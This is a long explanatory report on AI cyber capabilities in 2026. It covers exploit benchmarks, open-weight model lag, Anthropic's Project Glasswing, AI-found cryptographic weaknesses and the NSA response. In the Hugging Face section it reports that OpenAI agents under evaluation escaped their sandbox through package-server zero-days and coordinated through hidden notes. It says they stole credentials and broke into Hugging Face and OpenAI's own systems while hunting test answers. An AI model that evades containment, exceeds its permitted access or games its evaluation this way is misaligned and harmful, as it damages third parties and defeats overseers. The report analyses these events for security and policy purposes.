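| Firefox (18) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Firefox (18) | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Windows (21) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Windows (21) | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, wrote eight Firefox exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

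A real attack would take more work. The Firefox test used the engine on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an account on the machine. The researchers had also turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models.

The main result has independent support, however. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI whose weights anyone can download. For six Firefox releases, the model used fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

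### What Mythos Preview added

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for each ability separately.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests on exploits into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

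The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May 2026 was 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview produced five reports for them, one of which was a real but minor security flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools. The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence doesn't settle whether he is right.

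Epoch AI found that models able to write exploits can show that a suspected flaw is real, so people waste less time on false alarms.

### Moving through a network, and the lag of open models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Taking over one network of about 20 machines requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed a different simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. The simulations have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they test whether a model can find a path through a network but not whether someone would catch it.

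In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of models with openly available weights at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on short tasks and almost 7 on the simulated networks. A long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

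In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind. Its tests differed from AISI's, so the estimate does not mean that the gap has widened again. A single test can make the gap seem smaller than it is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models on CyberGym, a test of whether models can trigger known flaws. But Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym nearly exhausted, so a small lead on it means little.

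### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In May 2026, early users of Mythos Preview and its OpenAI rival found that people still had to direct the work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to.

OpenAI described the case in a technical report that August. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of the hacking. In the test, ExploitGym, models try to write working exploits for 898 known flaws. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them on isolated machines called sandboxes. The models had no direct internet access, but they could download software from an internal package server running JFrog's Artifactory.

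Agents in separate runs had been leaving one another notes on this server since May. The first note asked for a missing file, and the agents later used the notes to share passwords and tools as well. On July 8, they used zero-day vulnerabilities in Artifactory to reach the public internet through the server. JFrog's next release notes listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

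The agents were looking for the answers to the test. In OpenAI's experience, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed in the notes. Hugging Face was a likely place to find solutions because people share test data there.

On July 10, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The next day, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's machines reveal internal passwords when it processed the file. Another malicious dataset let the agents run commands. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access to several groups of machines.

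The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, and obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system. OpenAI's report does not mention any theft of model weights.

Hugging Face's technical timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The last action came after the security team cut off network access. The agents had spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, according to the timeline as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

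### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system linked the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 log entries to work out what the intruder had touched. It says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face could not use the leading commercial models to analyze the logs. The work required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its network. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run on their own machines before they need one.

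AI was probably more useful in the investigation than in stopping the break-in, given how far the agents got first. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend, so weekend cover may have been part of the problem. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

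| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using the notes, and forbidden internet access | The report gives no response |
| June 27 | Scanning of the internal network | Traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 5 | An intruder's administrator account on the package server, after an outage | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7 |
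| July 17 | Hugging Face's public disclosure the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity on its research network | Began stopping the test after about five and a half hours |

The July 19 alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. More than two and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data.

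OpenAI only realised on July 20 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response to the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack the next day, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model.

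OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the team already had an alert two weeks before the break-in and decided not to stop the test. A new rule addresses this problem more directly, because staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

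In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for its commercial coding agent could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99 percent. This helps ordinary customers but would not restrain someone running stolen weights.

According to OpenAI, its models and another company's also went beyond the permitted scope in an evaluation that AISI began on July 25, this time inside simulated networks.

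### Project Glasswing and the backlog of fixes

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start on attackers. It gave about 50 partners access to its Mythos Preview model to search important software for flaws. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 using Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla had also greatly improved its methods for steering the models and filtering their reports, as it explains in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), so the increase is not due to the model alone.

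Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. By May, people had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real flaws and 62 percent were real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

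The backlog has grown since then. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counted more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records and only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes.

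*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. That can't be right, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws. The count may be too low even for open-source software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes in September while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the mismatch is in Anthropic's own records.

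Garrity also found that, among flaws with severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. Overrated reports make it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first.

Companies can fix flaws faster when the code is their own. Anthropic says customers used its Claude Security tool to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But the number of fixes doesn't show how many break-ins they prevented. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it attributed to Anthropic, which could mean that the fixes arrived in time or that few of the flaws were worth attacking.

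### Which side gains, and when

A defender has to deal with every usable flaw because an attacker needs only one. The defender's advantage is access to the code before anyone else.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI tool finds 90 of them. If the defender runs the tool before release and fixes all 90, an attacker with the same tool may find nothing. That depends on the tool finding the same flaws each time. If each search instead finds a random 90 percent of the flaws present, the attacker will find about nine of the ten that remain.

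Curl's experience suggests considerable overlap, since Mythos Preview found little that earlier tools had missed. But by November Anthropic had marked only 4.4 percent of its findings as duplicates, though that share could rise as people check more of them. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

Even if defenders find every flaw first, they still have to get the fixes onto people's computers before attackers turn those fixes into exploits. Users who install a fix within 20 days are safe if attackers need 30 days to build an exploit from it, but are exposed for up to 19 days if attackers need only one.

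Firefox is among the faster programs to update, yet the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied were public for a median of 19 days before they reached users. With Microsoft's automatic update service, a Windows fix typically takes seven days to reach 90 percent of devices, and a device may not have to restart until day 11. AI-assisted code review can increase the risk for a while, because attackers can learn from each additional fix how to attack devices that do not yet have it.

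This will probably help people who update quickly and hurt those who cannot. Medical devices and factory control systems often have to wait for a maintenance period. Some AI companies are also slow to update, and attackers were exploiting one Ray flaw more than eight months after a fix came out. Mozilla has started releasing its smaller Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. Xiao and colleagues also recommend rewriting important software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which would remove many flaws at once.

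A company that serves an AI model has some advantage in fixing software flaws, because it controls the machines and doesn't have to wait for millions of users to install an update. But searching its code for flaws is not enough. The agents at Hugging Face used leaked credentials as well as software flaws, and even a perfect code review would have left those credentials in the public dataset.

### Who should have the most capable models

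In May, Anthropic argued that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview, so it restricted access to the model. Some security professionals thought the alarm was excessive. Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called the model a real advance but said the reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effect on actual attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details needed to check its claims.

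Restricted release can only give defenders more time. If open models stay 6 to 7 months behind, defenders have from April until about October or November before similar abilities become available without safeguards. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match Mythos Preview's jump than they took to match earlier models. Either way, the delay does little good if the flaws found in the meantime remain unfixed.

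OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration suits security firms, but a small company may not have signed up before discovering an intruder. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the break-in, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

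Z.AI limited GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks, then published the weights. Fixing a single serious flaw in open-source software takes about that long, so the delay could not have given defenders much of a lead.

Once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor its use. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the safety group SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, still considered it much less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Open weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when commercial models blocked its investigation.

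The case for restricting access is strongest for writing exploits, where Mythos Preview made the clearest advance. It is weaker for finding flaws, because older models already do this well and many defenders need the help. The two are hard to separate, because writing an exploit is one of the best ways to check that a flaw is real. Restricting access also works only as long as nobody steals the weights.

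## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

AI models that search software for flaws can also search encryption for them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found bugs in several major cryptographic libraries, which are shared code that programs use to encrypt data. Anthropic said the model had also found weaknesses in the mathematics of some encryption methods. Mathematical weaknesses are usually much harder to fix than bugs in code.

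### Faulty code, weak mathematics and short keys

A programmer can implement a sound cryptographic method badly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes Heartbleed, a bug discovered in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords. The underlying mathematics was sound, and a corrected version of the library fixed the problem.

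A mathematical weakness is a shortcut that works no matter how carefully people write the code. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into two primes. Someone trying to split 8,051 by testing each prime in turn would succeed on the 23rd, 83. But 8,051 is also 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. This trick is fast only when the primes are close together, so RSA programs choose primes that are far apart. If a shortcut worked against every key, people would have to replace the method at both ends of each connection.

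A cryptographic method with good code and no known shortcut can still be broken if its keys are too short. As computers get faster, they can break longer keys. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues split an 829-bit number of the kind RSA uses into its two primes. By a standard formula for the best published factoring method, a 1024-bit number takes roughly 200 times as much work, and a 2048-bit number, a common size today, takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. Lengthening the keys solves the problem and is usually easier than changing the cryptographic method.

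AI models have found both faulty code and weak mathematics.

### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition opened in 2022 by NIST, which sets American cryptography standards, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a simple lattice in a complicated way, and the private key is roughly the way back to the simple description. To find the private key, an attacker has to solve the lattice isomorphism problem, which means finding the rotation that takes one description of a lattice to another description of the same lattice.

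Some lattices have symmetries that make this easier. For example, if you turn a sheet of graph paper by 90 degrees, every corner lands where another corner was. Earlier research had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a suitable symmetry could use it against HAWK, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible until Mythos Preview did it.

The symmetry in HAWK roughly halves the effective length of the key. This is loosely like learning that an eight-digit code is a palindrome, so that a thief has to guess only the first four digits and 100 million possibilities shrink to 10,000. For the smallest key, the estimated work falls from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, the work would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. The real steps are slower, but the attack is practical enough that Anthropic released a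 program that carries it out.

HAWK's designers had offered the smallest key as a challenge to attackers, not for real use. The larger keys are still impractical to attack, because the work required still grows exponentially with key length. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so the attack has probably ended its chances of becoming a standard. The attack does not affect the other candidates or lattice cryptography in general.

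The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. Late failures like this are a normal part of choosing a standard. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke the candidate SIKE in an hour on a laptop.

### Seven rounds of AES

AES, the usual symmetric encryption method, scrambles data by repeating the same operation in rounds. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. They already had theoretical attacks on seven rounds, and Mythos Preview made the best attack of one type 200 to 800 times faster.

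Attacks of this type work from both ends of an encryption and meet in the middle. Suppose a message is encrypted with one secret key and then another, each with 1,000 possible values. Trying every pair takes up to a million attempts. An attacker who knows the original message can instead encrypt it with each possible first key and store the 1,000 results in a table, then partly decrypt the final text with each possible second key and look for a match. This takes about 2,000 operations but requires storing the table.

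In one stage of the earlier attack on AES, the attacker tried 256 values of an unknown quantity and looked up each one in a table. Mythos Preview devised a new kind of fingerprint for the table entries, which it called a Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup replaces 256. It takes longer to calculate, which would have offset some of the gain, but the model found other ways to reduce the work. The overall speedup depends on how one measures the running time.

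Even the improved attack is far from practical. The attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing with the same key, which would take about 1.3 trillion years at a trillion texts a second. The attacker must then perform around 2⁸⁹ operations, which would take about 20 million years at a trillion operations a second.

The full cipher has three more rounds. Each one mixes the data again and adds more key material, which greatly increases how much the attacker has to guess. No published attack on all ten rounds is much better than trying the 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An 800-fold gain amounts to less than ten bits, so one or two more gains of that size would not make an attack on the full cipher practical.

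### What people contributed, and how long they spent checking

One Anthropic researcher supervised each project, and neither researcher was an expert in the relevant kind of cryptography. On HAWK, the researcher mostly advised on keeping track of ideas and choosing software for calculations. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

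For AES, the researcher built software that let the model propose and test ideas. In the first runs, the model stopped early, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own setup to search for new ideas. Over the next three days it needed only three substantive prompts, instructing it to aim for a serious result and not to switch to another cipher. By the end it had produced a billion tokens.

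Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it, including time spent learning the subject. Nobody can run the attack, so they had to check the reasoning and count the operations on paper. The HAWK attack is easier to test because researchers can generate a random key, run the program and see whether it recovers the key. The HAWK result is therefore better supported, and it is also more important. Machine-checked proofs could help with results like the AES attack, but an expert would still have to check that the formal statement describes the real cipher.

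The HAWK attack mostly combines tools that specialists already knew, and a model that can read the whole literature and try thousands of combinations is well suited to finding such attacks. Public-key methods probably offer more openings of this kind than symmetric ciphers like AES. Public-key methods depend on tidy mathematical structure, because the owner of the private key must be able to undo a calculation that nobody else can. Only a few such structures are known, and few people have studied them. Symmetric ciphers don't need this kind of structure, so their designers can make them as messy as they like.

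### Other ciphers and CryptanalysisBench

Anthropic then tried the model on more ciphers and got some surprisingly practical attacks on weakened versions:

| Target | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Smallest key | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Impractical | 200–800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts and 2⁸⁶ steps | Fewer than 2³⁰ texts and under an hour on a desktop computer |
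| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | More than 2⁷⁰ pairs of texts and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical |

LEA is an internationally standardised cipher for small, low-power devices. The model greatly improved an attack on a version of LEA with 11 fewer rounds than the full cipher, but the attack does not work on the full cipher. Anthropic could confirm the improvement by recovering random keys, although it had not yet worked out why some keys are harder to recover than others. The model also improved attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1, each by less than tenfold.

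Anthropic worked with researchers at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a standard test of language models on many ciphers. Anthropic plans to use it to track how the models' abilities change, and others can run it too. It should measure those abilities more fairly than a list of individual discoveries, because it also shows how often a model fails. However, progress on weakened ciphers will not necessarily carry over to full ones, since designers add extra rounds to prevent that.

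Anthropic says that a year earlier language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. It expects the models to be most useful against the many less popular cryptographic methods that few experts have examined closely.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic published results found by AI about the lattices behind two of the post-quantum standards that NIST has adopted, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

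Both use structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers generates a much larger table. In ML-KEM, 256 numbers determine a block of 65,536, because each row follows from the one before. This keeps keys small and calculations fast, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to look for.

The new attack uses a quantum computer to exploit this structure. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser says that threatening today's systems would take a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions". In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) writes that the attack does not improve on known attacks by ordinary computers or weaken systems based on unstructured lattices.

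Anthropic agrees that the attack is not practical, but says the work has left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods on the existing timetable (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

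Ben-Sasson (2026) argues in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* that AI is good at spotting lattice patterns, so people should also have hash-based methods ready and be able to switch between the two. He runs StarkWare and helped to invent a hash-based proof system, so he has a stake in hash-based methods. Still, his advice to avoid depending on one kind of mathematics is sound whichever kind turns out to be stronger.

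### The warning of December 2

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a press release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name an algorithm.

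The warning was about a separate discovery, although many people assumed it was about the lattice papers. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the next day that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms already in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

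In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

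As Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, nobody has said publicly whether the findings only weaken the assumptions behind the affected methods or break them completely. A valid attack can be very far from a usable one, as the result on seven-round AES shows. Without naming his sources, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is compatible with the official statements if the computing power needed is very large.

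Some commentators have tried to identify the affected algorithm from guidance the NSA published with its warning. However, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency asked operators to remove several methods because they are not approved for government use. A method could therefore be on that list for reasons unrelated to the new discoveries.

### The reported request to pause research

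On December 3, the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

VandeHei gives a similar account. He reports that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent than the other two, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause. It is unclear whether all of them did. The companies' joint statement neither mentions the request nor announces a pause.

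The NSA denied on December 8 that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two accounts could partly be about different things, since a pause in one area of research would not slow AI as a whole. Without a published request or a named witness, outsiders cannot tell exactly what the agency asked for.

### The case for keeping the findings secret

When researchers find a flaw in software, they usually tell its maker privately and publish the details after a fix is available. Anthropic did much the same with HAWK, telling the designers in June and publishing in July. This was easy because nobody was using HAWK.

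Replacing a cryptographic method that is in use takes years, so the same approach would mean delaying publication for much longer. Publication would help attackers until the replacement is complete and would also put old messages at risk. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they have the means. That data could include model weights intercepted as they travelled between data centres.

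Even from an announcement without details, a rival laboratory now knows that there is something to find. That knowledge could help, because Mythos Preview made no progress on AES until a researcher persuaded it that the search was worthwhile. Naming the algorithm would narrow the search a great deal. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the work, since the companies are responsible for their own security.

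But secrecy helps only until someone else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses independently, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find them too, and the companies note that other research laboratories exist.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing research

Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, and welcomes closer cooperation between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust modern cryptography because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it. She doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause would leave defenders knowing less without stopping their adversaries.

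She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite her to defend their own research. Her argument doesn't depend on her commercial interest or theirs, but it is strongest for research that outsiders can read. The secret findings have not had the open scrutiny that she considers the source of cryptography's strength. If the companies continue the research but keep the results secret, they follow her advice about discovery but lose much of the benefit she expects from it.

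A pause would make most sense if it were short and covered only attacks on methods already in use, because defenders cannot replace those methods quickly. It would make much less sense for new standards, because finding a weakness early avoids having to replace the standard later.

### Who knows, and who decides

Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, is troubled by how few people know what the companies found. He understands that those people are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to information about the most important event of their careers if they spoke out. Academic cryptographers have mostly kept quiet about the private findings. Knowledge of the findings extends somewhat beyond two companies and one government, to the NCSC, and Cloudflare's chief executive has said that his company was briefed. But nobody who knows about the findings is free to explain them to the public.

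NIST said in a short statement on December 3 that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards and will soon set a faster timetable for retiring older methods. But Soghoian notes that NIST named no algorithms and apparently did not address the private findings. He worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption without enough planning or testing, and cause outages in important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, has tried to calm them by calling the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency.

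The NSA's two jobs, protecting American communications and breaking other people's codes, can conflict. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could answer. If it did know, the public lost years in which to replace the affected methods at an ordinary pace.

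The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not apply to mathematical attacks. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. VandeHei calls the government's handling of the findings smart and proactive, but he also compares the NSA's wider, largely hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime.

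A small group of cryptographers with no ties to the companies or the intelligence agencies could check the findings and say publicly how urgent the problem is. They would have to keep the details of the attack secret, but the public would no longer have to rely entirely on organisations with a stake in the answer.

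## Using AI to design, check and run cryptography

The AI models that find weaknesses in cryptography can also help people build and maintain it. AI agents have already written proofs for encryption code that Microsoft uses, but AI-designed ciphers and AI-managed keys are still mostly ideas.

### Designing new methods

Anthropic hopes that AI will eventually help design stronger cryptographic schemes. In the nearer term, it proposes that models review each new specification before anyone adopts it, as Mythos Preview did with HAWK. Goldwasser also wants designers to combine AI with human expertise, and to choose key sizes that withstand the better attacks AI will find.

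To choose a key size, designers need to know how much computation the best attack would take, and AI already helps them estimate this. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of outside cryptographers, used AI models to optimise the quantum attack in Anthropic's November lattice papers and estimate the computation it would need. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to break the smallest version of ML-KEM.

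The attack still matters to designers because the computation it requires grows slowly with block size. For a fixed number of blocks, it takes roughly n^(c log n) operations, where n is the size of each block and c is a constant. This is 2^(64c) for n = 256 and 2^(81c) for n = 512. Doubling the block size therefore raises the exponent by only 27 percent, whereas designers had expected it to roughly double. ML-KEM reaches its higher security levels by adding more blocks of size 256 instead of using larger ones, and the group recommends the highest level each application can support.

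Computers have designed ciphers before. In 2016, Martín Abadi and David Andersen at Google trained three neural networks together. The first, Alice, encrypted short random messages with a secret key. Bob tried to recover the messages using the key, and Eve tried without it. Training rewarded Alice and Bob when Bob succeeded and Eve failed. Bob eventually recovered the messages almost perfectly, and Eve did only a little better than guessing.

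This result shows only that Alice and Bob could defeat Eve. Almost anyone can design a cipher they cannot break themselves, because they overlook the same weaknesses when attacking it as when designing it. Eve was a small network that could only observe, whereas a real attacker can also use algebra, far more computing power and messages of their own choosing. In 2018, Murilo Coutinho and colleagues let Eve choose messages, and their networks learned the one-time pad. This century-old method is unbreakable but needs a fresh random key as long as the message, so encrypting a terabyte of weights would require a terabyte of key.

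A language model that reviews its own design has a similar problem. A separate model that finds nothing may not have tried hard, as when Mythos Preview at first gave up on AES. The Cryptography Incident Review Group therefore asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

### Writing code together with a proof

AI-written cryptographic code can be very poor without good checks. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) examined 240 programs written by three older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 23 percent of the programs compiled, and a specialised scanner found vulnerabilities in 57 percent of those that did. A general-purpose scanner raised just two alarms, both false.

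Current models are much better at programming, so these rates are out of date. But one of the common mistakes was reusing a nonce, a number that must be different for each message encrypted with the same key. Ordinary tests can miss this flaw because the program still encrypts and decrypts correctly. An eavesdropper, however, can combine two of its encrypted messages to cancel out the encryption and learn how the originals differ.

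Formal verification is a stricter check. It starts with a specification, an exact mathematical description of what the program should do. An AI agent then writes a proof that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, and a separate program checks the proof. People don't have to trust the agent's reasoning, because the checker rejects invalid steps.

For example, ML-KEM repeatedly computes remainders after division by 3,329. Division is slow, so the program multiplies the number by 1,290,168 and drops the last 32 binary digits of the result to get the quotient. For 5,000 the quotient is 1, so the remainder is 5,000 − 3,329 = 1,671. The proof shows that this shortcut works for every number below 6,658 and never produces a number too large for the computer to store. A tester could try all 6,658 inputs to this step, but not every input to all of ML-KEM, which uses 256-bit random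 values.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes work on SymCrypt, the library that provides most of the cryptography in Windows. The team found minor flaws while verifying code already in use for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. Including experimental code, they verified 16,700 lines of Rust code, which took 237,000 lines of specifications, proofs and supporting material.

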